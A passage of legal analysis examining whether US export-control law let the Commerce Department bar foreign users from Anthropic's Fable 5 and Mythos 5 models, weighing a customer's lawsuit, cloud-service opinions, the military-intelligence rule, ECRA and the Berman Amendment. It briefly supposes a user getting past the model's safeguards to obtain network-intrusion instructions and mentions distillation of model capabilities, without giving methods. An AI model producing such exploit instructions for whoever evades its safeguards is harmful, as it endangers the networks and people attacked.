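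Much of the commentary on the letter focuses on deemed exports. Harvard Law Review, for example, concludes that if Fable 5's answers release nothing, Commerce had no authority to restrict foreign nationals within the United States. That would not have been enough for Legion, because its foreign developers were in Canada. They came under the ordinary definition of an export, which depends on whether an item crosses the border, not on the recipient's nationality. Unlike the deemed-export rule, that definition also covers object code, so a company that emails a compiled program to Toronto has exported it.

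Legion therefore needed an argument that applied both inside and outside the United States. Its argument was that customers receive a model's answers but never the model itself.

### What a customer receives

The weights, architecture and source code stay on Anthropic's servers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

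This matters because the EAR, in BIS's words from 2016, "do not control services as such". BIS named two exceptions, which are Americans' work on missiles and on chemical or biological weapons in various countries, and servicing an item involved in a violation of the rules. Neither covers drafting lawsuits. But BIS also said it regulates any item that changes hands in the course of a service. A consultant who emails a foreign client a controlled blueprint still needs a license, so Legion also had to show that nothing controlled is transferred with the model's answers.

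In 2008 someone asked BIS whether companies needed export licenses to rent out computing power over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that this service was outside the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". For the same reason, the provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. Anthropic switched off both models in June 2026 because it could not reliably check what nationality its users were.

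The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) is closer to the facts of Fable 5. It concerned an online store whose customers used a complete application on the seller's server without downloading it. BIS decided that "there is no export of software", because the foreign user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. BIS also said that some foreign governments could use certain controlled encryption programs on an American server without a license, although sending them the programs would require one. A controlled program can therefore need a license to be sent abroad even though using it remotely is not an export. DeButts (2014) drew the same conclusion for companies that sell software as an online service.

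The Bureau of Industry and Security also lists a 2011 opinion on cloud computing and deemed exports. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on all three opinions, which were still on the agency's website at the end of June 2026.

These opinions do not settle the matter. Each answers one inquirer on the facts given, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. The customers in that case brought their own programs and data, and the provider could not see what they ran. Anthropic supplies the program, and its answers may contain knowledge the customer never had. The phrase "processed data" describes the output of a photo editor better than that of a model that can write an exploit from a one-line request. BIS also wrote in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology in this context". Still,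 the opinions are Legion's best evidence because they deal directly with foreign users abroad.

For a foreign customer inside the United States, there must also be a release. BIS explained in 2016 that an inspection counts as a release only if it reveals technology. "Merely seeing an item briefly" may not be enough, and "theoretical or potential access" is not a release. Harvard Law Review relies on the remark about potential access, but that remark better fits someone who has an account and has not used it than someone who uses the model all day. The requirement that technology be revealed is more useful, because a customer can learn what Fable 5 can do from a thousand conversations without learning any of the numbers that make it work.

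Universities apply the same distinction to laboratory equipment. The University of Pittsburgh tells its researchers that a foreign person in the United States can operate a controlled item without a license, but that disclosing the technology or source code behind it may require one.

The exclusion of object code also helps such a customer. An engineer from India working in San Jose can receive a whole compiled program without a deemed export occurring. It would be odd if the same engineer needed a license to send questions to a program that stays on someone else's server.

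BIS has written a rule that counts online availability as an export, but it has no such rule for software in general. Under section 734.17, a company exports certain encryption software by making it available for transfer to people abroad without taking adequate precautions. Even this rule is about people obtaining a copy. The rules on passwords do not cover using a model online either. A company may need a license to hand over a password if it knows that this will release controlled technology, but a Fable 5 login gives the customer answers, not the model's weights.

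In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Mayer Brown wrote about the letter on 30 June. Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein treat the bill as a sign that BIS did not yet have this power. It is weaker evidence than the cloud opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims, and a vote in one chamber does not change the law.

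### How Commerce could reply

In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless gives the government's case, which is that export controls "have always reached intangible technology and software" and that a frontier model, useful to both civilians and armies, is the kind of capability they exist to govern. Remote use can also be as good as having a copy. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* made this point about the 2014 opinion, noting that a foreigner who runs Adobe Photoshop on an American server uses it just as if it were on his own hard drive.

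If the danger is what a foreign intelligence officer could do with Fable 5, it hardly matters where the weights are. That is a good reason to have a rule about remote access, but reading the existing rules to cover remote access goes too far, because the cloud applications that BIS cleared in 2014 would then be exports as well.

#### Distillation

Commerce could argue that the model does cross the border, a little at a time, when a rival laboratory trains its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. It could say that the collected answers are information necessary for developing the rival's model, and that Anthropic handed them over in written exchanges. Anthropic would have trouble dismissing the risk, since it has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way.

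The Harvard Law Review essay offers two replies. The first is again that potential access is not a release. The second is that BIS excludes object code from deemed exports even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover source code from it, slowly and with difficulty. The essay argues that the possibility of distillation therefore should not turn a model's answer into a release either. This is a fair point about customers inside the United States, but it does not apply to a laboratory in Shanghai, because sending object code there is an ordinary export.

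A better reply is that distillation requires collecting answers in bulk and training a model on them. A company that asks Fable 5 to help build a drafting tool is not doing that. Even successful distillation produces a new model with its own weights, which imitates the original more or less well. The risk might justify requiring a license for very heavy users, or for particular laboratories that BIS names, but it is much harder to see how it justifies requiring one for the first question from any foreigner anywhere.

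#### Answers as technology

Rozenshtein's suggestion avoids the problem of release because it applies to single answers. Suppose a customer in Toronto gets past Fable 5's safeguards and obtains step-by-step instructions for building a tool that breaks into a company's network. Rozenshtein lists equipment and software for cyberattacks among the items the regulations cover, so the instructions could be information necessary for developing a covered item. If so, they would count as technology, and Anthropic would have sent them out of the country. If the customer were a foreign person in San Jose, the answer would be a written exchange of technology and therefore a release.

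This is Commerce's best argument, and BIS's earlier statements support it. The agency accepted in 2014 that a cloud service might export technology even when it exports no software, and in 2016 that calling something a service does not exempt the items that pass through it. An engineer who emailed the same instructions to Toronto would have exported them, and it is not obvious why the result should differ when a model writes them.

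However, the argument covers only a small part of what Fable 5 produces. Information that does not meet the definition of technology, such as a discovery request or a birthday poem, is outside the EAR. Published information is also outside the EAR, so an answer that repeats a public description of a software flaw would need no license, though exploit code that the model had just written might need one.

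The theory also does not make the model itself a controlled technology. To control it as technology, Commerce would have to name some other item that the model is necessary for developing, producing or using, and according to Mayer Brown the letter named none. BIS's examples of the forms technology can take include "models", alongside blueprints and diagrams, but Mayer Brown traces the word back to at least 1996, when BIS cannot have had a product like Fable 5 in mind.

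Because only some answers would be dangerous, Commerce would have to defend a ban on all foreign use as a precaution. Rozenshtein explains that it would need to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to prevent those answers, which was in dispute after the Amazon finding. Even if Commerce could prove this, the definitions apply to items that someone sends or reveals, and an answer that nobody has requested does not yet exist. Similarly, an engineer can take a foreign client's call without a license, even if explaining a controlled process to that client might require one.

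### What the letter named

Neither reply fits the letter Lutnick signed. According to Harvard Law Review, he imposed the requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not refer to individual outputs. If Bloomberg is right that he gave no basis for the restrictions, distillation cannot have been his stated reason either. Mayer Brown suggests a narrower reading, in which BIS was trying to address the models' offensive outputs and was not claiming power over AI models generally. That may well have been officials' concern, but a letter written for that purpose could have required a license for certain kinds of answers. Anthropic could then have kept serving customers like Legion while it worked on its filters.

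Taken literally, the letter may not have applied to ordinary customers. A license requirement for exports, reexports and transfers of the model does not cover answering a prompt if doing so is none of these. A former Commerce adviser told Bloomberg that the letter might not cover chatbot access. Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, was harsher, writing that "there's no 'export' here to restrict" and calling the letter "legally deeply flawed".

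These two criticisms could have led to different rulings. If the letter went beyond Commerce's powers, a judge could have set it aside. If it did not cover remote use, a judge could have left it in place and declared that Anthropic had been free to serve Legion all along.

Commerce thought that the letter did cover remote use. When Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June, he told Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export Mythos 5 to certain partners and their foreign employees, according to Reddie. Those partners used the model on Anthropic's servers, so the exemption would have been pointless if remote use had never needed a license. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also took the order to be aimed at "mere usage". Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by relying on the literal reading under threat of criminal penalties.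 But Commerce's view of its letter does not change the regulations' definition of an export.

### Five cases under the rules

How the rules apply depends on a person's location and status and on what Anthropic provides. While the 12 June letter was in force, five cases involving people connected with Legion or Anthropic might have come out as follows.

| Case | Rule that applies | License needed if remote use is an export or release? | License needed if it is not? |
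|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian developer using Fable 5 in Canada | Ordinary export | Yes | No |
| The same developer using it on a visit to San Jose | Deemed export | Yes | No |
| Permanent resident using it in San Jose | None | No | No |
| US citizen using it on a trip to Canada | Ordinary export | Probably | No |
| Foreign Anthropic employee in San Francisco who handles the weights | Deemed export | Yes | Probably |

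Legion's arguments depend on where the developer is, even if the laptop, account and prompts are the same. For a developer at home in Canada, Legion would have to rely mainly on the cloud opinions. If the same developer were in San Jose, Legion could also argue that nothing had been revealed to the developer and that even object code is excluded. Commerce therefore had an easier case against Legion's actual developers than it would have had against a foreign programmer working in California.

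The permanent resident is not a foreign person. Under section 734.18, transferring technology or software to the resident from someone else in the United States is not an export, so Anthropic could have given this customer even the model weights without a license.

The American in Canada is not a foreign person either, but sending technology out of the United States is ordinarily an export, whoever receives it. Under an exception for encrypted data, BIS does not count sending unclassified technology or software abroad as an export if it has strong end-to-end encryption, no third party can decrypt it, and nobody intentionally stores it in Russia or certain other countries. If Anthropic's connection met those conditions, the American could perhaps have used Fable 5 in Toronto even on Commerce's view of the law. A Canadian colleague there could not have, because on that view decrypting the answer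 would release the technology to a foreign person.

BIS also has a license exception for technology that employees of American companies take or receive on trips abroad. Anthropic could hardly have relied on it after Lutnick had demanded an individual license for every destination.

The employee is Commerce's easiest case. Rozenshtein calls the weights "the actual technology item itself", and according to Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them is probably a release. But weights also have much in common with object code, because they are numbers for a computer to run and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads source code. If a court treated them as object code, the deemed-export rule would not apply even to the employee. BIS had classified certain weights as technology in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it was not applying that rule in June 2026.

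### Whether Fable 5 was already published

Legion had another possible argument, which could work even if remote use is an export. Published software is not subject to the EAR, and Harvard Law Review calls this exception, in section 734.7, a "plausible out" for Anthropic. Software is published when its owner has made it "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". BIS gives libraries, open conferences and public websites as examples of ways to publish.

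Information can count as published even if people have to pay for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives the example of a subscription that anyone can buy, and it explained in 2016 that copyright is not one of the restrictions that stop information from counting as published. Fable 5 was on sale to the general public, and Anthropic said its users numbered in the hundreds of millions. On those facts, Fable 5 looks similar to the subscription in BIS's example.

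Fable 5 differs from a magazine because its subscribers never received a copy they could pass on. They used a program that stayed on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic could also withdraw access, as it did for every customer on the evening of 12 June, whereas a publisher cannot take back the books it has sold. Legion's own complaint is consistent with this. MLex quotes it as claiming a "contractual right and license" to use the product, which describes access that someone else controls. Mythos 5 is even further from being published, because only vetted organisations could use it.

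The exception is also hard to reconcile with Legion's main argument. If customers never received the model, Anthropic exported nothing to them, but it did not publish the model to them either. Legion could still have argued in the alternative, as lawyers often do, that whatever Commerce thought Anthropic was sending abroad, Anthropic was offering to everyone. The exception would have mattered only if the judge rejected the main argument, and to apply it the judge would still have had to find that a service Anthropic could withdraw at any time was available "without restrictions".

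The exception fits open-weight models, whose developers post the weights for anyone to download. If Anthropic had posted Fable 5's weights, section 734.7 would probably have put them outside the EAR, even though a foreign military could then have run the model with no safeguards. When BIS was revising the definition, one commenter called internet posting a "loophole", but the agency confirmed that published software was outside the regulations. Anthropic had kept its weights private, partly for safety, so it could not easily use the exception.

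## Whether the laws Commerce cited allowed the order

Legion could have won even if the court had agreed with Commerce that Anthropic exports Fable 5 whenever a foreigner uses it. Most exports need no license, so Lutnick needed a legal basis for demanding one, and he cited two. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR let him act at once, but only to keep American items from the military intelligence services of certain countries. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA is not limited to certain countries, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment.

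### The military-intelligence rule

In ECRA, Congress directed the President to impose controls in connection with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and foreign military intelligence services. BIS cited this directive as its reason for writing new rules in January 2021. The current text is in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Under paragraph (a), a company needs a license if it knows that an item is meant for a "military-intelligence end use" or "military-intelligence end user" of a listed country. Under paragraph (b), which Lutnick cited, BIS may tell even a company without that knowledge that it needs a license for "specific exports" because there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," one of those uses or users.

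The listed countries are Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, along with a few others under heavy US restrictions, such as Iran and North Korea.

The definitions narrow the rule further. An end user is an "intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services" or of a national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. Civilian spy agencies come under a different section, 744.21, which Lutnick did not cite. An end use means developing, operating, repairing or otherwise working on weapons and other military items that support one of these organisations. A GRU officer who asked Fable 5 to look for flaws in a bank's software would be an end user, but his request might not count as an end use. Commerce therefore had a better argument about who might get the models than about how the models would be used.

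Legion's foreign developers were Canadians working from Canada, which is not a listed country. Outside the listed countries, the rule covers only organisations that BIS has named, and none of them is Canadian. Britain is not on the list either, but according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*, Trump refused British prime minister Keir Starmer's request for an exemption.

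The licensing procedure also fits Legion badly. An applicant under section 744.22 must give BIS all the information it has about the military-intelligence use or user, and BIS reviews the application "with a presumption of denial". If Anthropic had applied for a license to serve Legion's developers in Canada, it would have had no such user to describe, but the presumption would still have applied. That presumption is sensible for a shipment that may be going to the GRU but strange for the staff of a small software company.

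### The argument from diversion

Commerce's best reply is that the rule covers "diversion" as well as direct use. Diversion happens when an item sold to an acceptable customer ends up with someone else. On this argument, Canada matters because a GRU officer could pretend to be there. He could route his connection through Toronto, set up a shell company there or pay a real customer for a Fable 5 login. Blocking Russia and China would not keep him out, and Anthropic could not reliably check anyone's nationality.

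The wording of paragraph (b) helps Commerce. BIS has to show only that the risk of diversion is unacceptable, not that anyone has diverted anything, and the rule does not define "unacceptable". Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding "a factual basis in public record", but called a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick told Anthropic that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks" in the models and that appropriate safeguards were now in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce was therefore citing diversion risks by late June, but Lutnick's remark does not show that it had evaluated them before 12 June.

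Officials had already worried about one customer, the South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had let use the earlier Mythos model. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that they considered export controls then but held off when Anthropic withdrew the company's access. A letter requiring a license for that company alone would have looked much more like the chip letters that Just Security described. The episode makes the fear of diversion more credible, but it also shows that the government could address concerns about one customer without cutting off all the others.

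To justify the worldwide requirement, Commerce would have needed to find that foreign access in general, including access from Canada, carried an unacceptable risk of reaching a listed country's military intelligence service. The Amazon finding does not establish this, because it concerns what someone could do with Fable 5 after getting past the safeguards, not who was likely to try. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick's letter did not mention cybersecurity.

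Commerce could argue that a very capable model, open to anyone with a credit card, was bound to attract foreign spies. That is probably true, but it is also true of many other useful products sold online. If the possibility of diversion alone were enough, BIS could use section 744.22(b) to require a worldwide license for almost any of them, and the list of countries would hardly limit anything. Phillips-Robins, the former Commerce adviser, made a similar objection, writing that export laws are "not a roving license to ban unsafe products".

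The letter was also poorly suited to preventing diversion. A spy who could pass for a Canadian could also pass for an American, and Anthropic needed no license to serve Americans in the United States. The letter kept such impostors out only because Anthropic shut down the models for everybody. Mythos 5 would have been much harder for a spy to reach than Fable 5 because only vetted organisations could use it, but he could have done more damage with it.

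Legion has the stronger argument here. Section 744.22(b) could probably support a license requirement for the listed countries, for suspicious customers elsewhere, and perhaps for anonymous accounts. It could cover every foreign person only if a judge let BIS call almost any risk unacceptable. How far a judge would defer to BIS on that is a separate question.

### The power over emerging technologies

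Section 4817 was a better basis for a worldwide control. The Secretary must consider which countries are already subject to export restrictions, and who might use the technology and for what, but he may still require a license for Canada. At a minimum, he must generally require one for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

However, this section lets him control only "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He may use "interim controls", such as "informing a person that a license is required for export", or he may publish regulations. An "is informed" letter is therefore a proper way to use section 4817(b)(1) if the technology qualifies.

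#### How the government identifies a technology

Subsection (a) requires the President to set up "a regular, ongoing interagency process" with the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and the heads of other agencies. The process is meant to identify emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security and that certain existing controls do not cover. The agencies must use public and classified information, reviews of foreign investments and advice from Commerce's technical committees.

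They must also consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how controls might affect its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread abroad. The process must "include a notice and comment period", in which the public can respond. The law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after ECRA became law, describes this as an "interagency, regular order process".

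If the agencies had taken these steps for Fable 5, Anthropic could have submitted its evidence that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws. That evidence bears on both foreign development and the likely effect of a control. Companies like Legion could have described what they would lose. The agencies would also have had to consider how barring Anthropic's foreign employees from its newest models would affect American research.

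Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, told ChinaTalk that the administration generally exempted emerging technologies from the deemed-export rules because of the effect on business in the United States. Lutnick expressly included deemed exports in the order.

#### Whether an interim control can come first

Commerce had no time for public comment on 12 June, so it would have had to argue that an interim control can precede the process. The word "interim" gives that argument some support, because a temporary measure is most useful before the government has finished its work. If every control had to wait for public comment, a company could send a dangerous technology abroad in the meantime.

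But Congress placed interim controls among the measures the Secretary may take on technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". The natural reading is that identification comes first and that "interim" refers to the time before BIS publishes a regulation. Suppose the agencies identify a new kind of chip-design software in March, after public comment, and BIS expects to need until December to write a regulation. If BIS learns in April that a company is about to send the software abroad, it can write to that company at once and require a license. Interim controls are therefore useful on this reading, and in an emergency BIS can still send letters under Part 744 when their conditions are met.

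Commerce could make a more modest argument. The process as a whole must include a comment period, but Congress did not expressly require a separate one for each product. If the agencies had already identified advanced AI models as an emerging technology after public comment, Commerce could perhaps have applied that decision to Fable 5 by letter. It would then have had to produce the earlier decision, and Lutnick is not known to have cited one. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power. If that is right, there is no earlier interim control to compare with this one.

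Legion's reading is stronger, because Commerce's main argument gives the words "identified pursuant to subsection (a)" almost no effect. Under that argument, the Secretary could decide alone that a technology was emerging and essential, control it by private letter, and involve the agencies and the public later or not at all.

#### Other limits in section 4817

Section 4817 covers "technology", whereas section 744.22(b) covers "any item subject to the EAR", which includes software. Legion could have argued that Fable 5 was software and so fell outside section 4817. Commerce would have replied that Congress used "emerging technologies" in the everyday sense, which includes AI. That reply is reasonable, so Legion would have done better to rely on the missing identification.

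Congress also allowed the Secretary not to require a license when a company sells a finished item that it generally makes available to its customers. Fable 5 resembles such an item, but the provision does not forbid the Secretary to control its sale, so it would not have decided the case for Legion.

The Commerce Secretary may not use section 4817 to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of IEEPA that protects informational materials. Legion's IEEPA argument was therefore directly relevant to the letter, even though Lutnick had not invoked that statute's emergency powers.

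### What Congress asked and what Kessler answered

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House raised most of these points in a letter to Lutnick of 18 June, five days before Legion sued. They asked him to answer twelve questions by 26 June. Representative Liccardo's office published the letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

The members asked Lutnick to confirm that he had acted under section 744.22(b) and to list every other authority he relied on. They asked for the facts behind the finding of an unacceptable risk, the technical evaluations that supported it and the names of the agencies or contractors that prepared those evaluations. They asked whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether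 officials had given the company the facts and a chance to fix the problem.

On section 4817, the members asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process before identifying the models as an emerging technology and, if not, on what basis it claimed authority to bypass it. They cited subsection (b)(2)(B), which covers the level of control, but clearly meant the comment requirement in subsection (a)(2)(C). They also asked whether Commerce would send similar letters to other developers, and whether it would use public rulemaking if it meant to apply the control generally.

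Commerce has published no reply. On 26 June, the day of the deadline, Lutnick relaxed the restrictions on Mythos 5 instead. On 3 August, five Democratic US senators asked the administration which authorities it intended to use for such restrictions, whether it would use export controls against foreign nationals inside the United States, and how that would be consistent with existing law. They gave the administration 30 days to respond.

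Kessler, the head of BIS, came closest to giving an answer at a budget hearing before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. He said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. S&P Global quotes him as saying that for "is informed" letters "we don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process" as for a license.

That is a good answer for section 744.22(b), which lets BIS notify a company without consulting anyone, but it does not address the House members' question about section 4817. Section 4817 requires several agencies to help decide what counts as an emerging technology before the Secretary controls it, which is separate from how BIS approves a particular letter. Kessler's testimony does not strictly rule out an earlier interagency decision about AI models, but such a decision would have been the obvious thing to mention.

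According to S&P Global, Kessler also told the committee that the agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination" of models whose developers stay out of the voluntary testing arrangements in Trump's June executive order. Neither provision lets Commerce require a license because a company declined voluntary testing. The remark came later and does not prove why Lutnick acted in June, but Legion could have used it to argue that the government saw export controls as a general way to make AI developers cooperate.

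Congress may learn more from Commerce's reports. Section 4817 requires the Secretary to report to eight committees at least every 180 days on what he has done under that section. A report covering the June letter is due by about 9 December 2026.

### The two provisions and the letter compared

| Question | Section 744.22(b) | Section 4817(b)(1) | The 12 June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can Commerce control? | Any item subject to the EAR | Emerging or foundational technology that the government has identified | Two named models, with no known identification |
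| What must justify the control? | An unacceptable risk involving military intelligence in listed countries | The technology is essential to national security | The military-intelligence risk, without supporting facts |
| Which exports can it cover? | Specific exports that carry the risk | Exports to any country, after considering restricted countries and likely users | All exports to any destination or foreign person |
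| What must come first? | Notice to the company | An interagency process with public comment, on the better reading | No interagency review, according to Kessler |

Lutnick could not get around the limits of one provision by citing the other. Section 744.22(b) let him act within hours, but only against a military-intelligence risk, while section 4817 gave him wider power but required a slower procedure. If he could combine the speed of the first with the breadth of the second, neither the country list nor the comment period would limit him.

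A narrower letter would have been easier to defend legally. Commerce could have required licenses for users in the listed countries and for particular customers it suspected. Anthropic could then have kept serving Legion, a known business that could identify its developers. Mayer Brown suggested that a control on advanced models in general could use 0Y521, a temporary category on the BIS control list. BIS would first have had to identify which technical features made a model dangerous and publish them.

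## Whether a model counts as protected informational material

Even if the agencies had identified Fable 5 as an emerging technology after public comment, Commerce would have faced another limit. Congress excluded "information or informational materials" from the President's emergency economic powers under IEEPA. Lutnick relied on ECRA rather than IEEPA, but ECRA contains the same limit.

### What the Berman Amendment protects

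The Berman Amendment, named after California congressman Howard Berman, is in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. It bars the President from restricting the export of informational materials to any country, "directly or indirectly" and "regardless of format or medium of transmission", whether the export is commercial or free. Its examples include publications, films, artworks, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds, and Congress made clear that the list is not complete.

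Congress passed the first version in 1988, after customs officers seized books and magazines arriving from embargoed countries. That version covered publications, films, tapes and "other informational materials". The Treasury Department, which runs most sanctions, took this to mean only physical objects, so broadcast signals were not protected. In 1994 Congress added the words about format and transmission, the word "information", and items such as compact discs and wire feeds. A document sent over the internet can therefore qualify as easily as a printed one.

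There are two exceptions. One covers material that falls under the espionage chapter of the criminal code, which has no obvious bearing on Fable 5. The other covers material "otherwise controlled for export" under two sections of the Export Administration Act of 1979. That exception is harder to apply because Congress repealed both sections in 2018.

### Legion's argument

In paragraphs 80 to 84 of its complaint, Legion claimed this protection for Fable 5 and its outputs, according to Harvard Law Review. According to War on the Rocks, Legion alleged that the letter "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", including IEEPA. Set out as premises and a conclusion, the argument is roughly this:

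1. IEEPA gives the President no power to regulate the export of informational materials, directly or indirectly.
2. Fable 5, or at least the text it sends to customers, is informational material.
3. The letter regulates the export of that material.
4. Therefore, IEEPA cannot support the letter.

Commerce could have accepted this conclusion and still defended the letter, because it was relying on ECRA. To defeat the letter, Legion also had to show that Commerce may not use ECRA to control what IEEPA protects.

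### Whether the limit binds an order under ECRA

That premise conflicts with Harvard Law Review's statement that IEEPA "carries a limit the EAR lacks", meaning the Berman Amendment. The statement may describe the regulations fairly, but BIS issues them under ECRA and cannot use them to exceed the authority Congress gave it.

Section 4813(b) of ECRA contradicts the essay. Under that section, the authority in ECRA "may not be used to regulate or prohibit" exports of anything that section 203(b) of IEEPA protects. Section 203(b) contains the Berman Amendment and is codified in the U.S. Code as section 1702(b). PolicyRisk's *Additional authorities* shows that the wording was the same in April 2026, two months before the letter.

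Section 4813(b) has an exception for when the President finds it necessary to impose controls, but it covers only paragraph (2) of section 203(b), on donations such as food, clothing and medicine. Informational materials are in paragraph (3), so the President cannot use this exception to bring them under ECRA. PolicyRisk summarises section 4813(b) as applying "unless the President finds it necessary" to impose controls, which omits the limit to paragraph (2) and makes the exception sound general.

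Legion's extra premise is therefore correct, and it applies to both provisions Lutnick cited. Section 744.22 is a regulation that depends on ECRA, and section 4817 separately refers to the same IEEPA exclusions.

Commerce would next have invoked the Berman Amendment's own exception for export-controlled material. *OFAC IEEPA ECRA*, a commentary on sanctions law, warned that the repeal of the 1979 act might affect the scope of the exemption. The exception may have lapsed with the act, or it may still cover items that BIS controlled under the act, since another part of the U.S. Code kept existing regulations and orders in force until BIS changed them. Treasury's definition in *Information and informational materials* also excludes items that were under the old controls in 1994 or that "thereafter become" subject to them. The exception doesn't help Commerce either way, because Anthropic released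 Fable 5 almost eight years after the repeal and BIS wrote the military-intelligence rule in 2021.

Commerce would need a judge to treat the reference to the 1979 act as a reference to ECRA. Congress updated some old references this way in section 4826, which, according to the text on Lexaris, replaces references to findings under the old act that a country supported terrorism with references to the same finding under ECRA. Congress made no such change for informational materials. Commerce's reading would also be circular, because BIS could not control informational materials except when it chose to.

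However, Commerce has a serious objection to Legion's reading, because "technology" under ECRA is a kind of information. If "any information" is exempt, BIS could not stop a company from emailing a secret chip design to Beijing, and Congress can hardly have created a system for controlling technology and cancelled it in the same statute. A judge would have to narrow the exemption. The most sensible way is probably to protect things that people read, watch or listen to for what they communicate, and leave industrial know-how to BIS.

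Legion could accept that compromise, because the legal documents its customers want would still be protected. Commerce could restrict working code for breaking into a network, but the letter was not limited to answers of that kind.

### The TikTok rulings

The closest precedents concern TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. President Trump used IEEPA against it in August 2020, and the next month Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross listed five kinds of prohibited transactions. The first prohibition would have stopped app stores from distributing or maintaining the app from 27 September, as Law & Crime reported. The other four were due to take effect on 12 November. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), the restrictions together would have effectively banned TikTok in the United States.

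In *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al*, Judge Nichols (2020) blocked the first prohibition on the day it was to take effect. He sits in the Washington court where Legion later sued. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the government had argued that it was restricting only transactions between businesses and had taken no action against users. Nichols replied that this "fails to grapple with IEEPA's text" (quoted in Treasury & Risk, 2020). He reasoned that the restrictions were meant to reduce the number of American users to zero, so Commerce was at a minimum "indirectly" regulating the informational materials those users sent. In December he blocked the other four prohibitions too.

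In *Marland v. Trump*, three TikTok creators sued in Philadelphia. Judge Wendy Beetlestone refused them an emergency order in September, partly because they had not shown irreparable harm from the restrictions due in November, but she blocked those restrictions on 30 October. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021), she found the videos "expressive and informative" and compared them to items on the statutory list. The Trump administration appealed in November (*Notice of Appeal*, 2020), but President Biden revoked the TikTok order in 2021 before any appeals court had decided the question.

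*Marland* would have encouraged Legion because the plaintiffs there were users of the company that the government's order targeted. But both judges were ruling on preliminary injunctions, so they decided only that the challengers were likely to win. Neither ruling would have bound the judge in Legion's case.

Fable 5 also differs from TikTok because it composes its answers itself, while TikTok distributes videos that people make. Commerce could argue that Anthropic exports the use of a machine and that the text is a by-product. Legion could answer that the Berman Amendment doesn't require a human author, just as a picture taken by an automatic camera is still a photograph.

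The government's worry was also different. In 2020 it feared that China would get Americans' data, which had little to do with the content of dance videos. In 2026 officials feared what Fable 5's answers would let people do. A judge willing to protect the videos might have been much more reluctant to protect a program that could write an exploit.

Commerce could also have pointed out that Congress did not repeat the word "indirectly", which Nichols relied on, in section 4813(b). It could have argued that ECRA therefore protects only the informational item itself, so a license requirement for a model is lawful even if it stops the answers as a side effect. Legion would have replied that ECRA takes over the whole exclusion, including the ban on indirect regulation. It could also have relied on Commerce's own theory of export. Anthropic sends a developer in Toronto only an answer, so if Commerce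 calls that an export, it is controlling a piece of text.

Nichols's second ground would have been of little use to Legion. IEEPA also protects personal communications, and he found that the TikTok restrictions would indirectly prevent them. But that protection applies only if the communications involve no "transfer of anything of value", and Legion was paying for Fable 5 because its answers were valuable.

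### From an e-book to model weights

Suppose Legion wrote a guide to California discovery and sold it as an e-book to a reader in Toronto. The e-book is a publication, and the Berman Amendment protects it even though Legion charges for it and delivers it as a download. The guide should still be protected if Fable 5 wrote all of it.

Legion would probably also win the argument that a drafted motion is protected, though this case is a little harder. A lawyer in San Jose might use Legion's software to draft a motion, correct it and email it to a client in Vancouver. The motion is a finished document meant to inform and persuade. It is not a publication in the ordinary sense, and only a handful of people will read it, but Congress protected "any information" without requiring a wide readership.

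If the client skips the lawyer and asks Fable 5 for the motion directly, the text that arrives in Vancouver could be identical. But here the motion did not exist when the client asked for it, so Anthropic was selling the work of writing it as well as the text.

The argument for protection is weakest for model weights. They contain information, as any computer file does, but people use them to generate new text and don't read them to learn anything. A film on a disc is also stored as numbers, but a player turns those numbers into the same film every time. If being data were enough to make weights informational materials, every program would qualify too, and BIS could not control software at all.

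Legion would therefore have done better to claim protection for Fable 5's answers than for the model itself. That claim would also have fit its main argument that customers never receive the model.

### Material that does not exist yet

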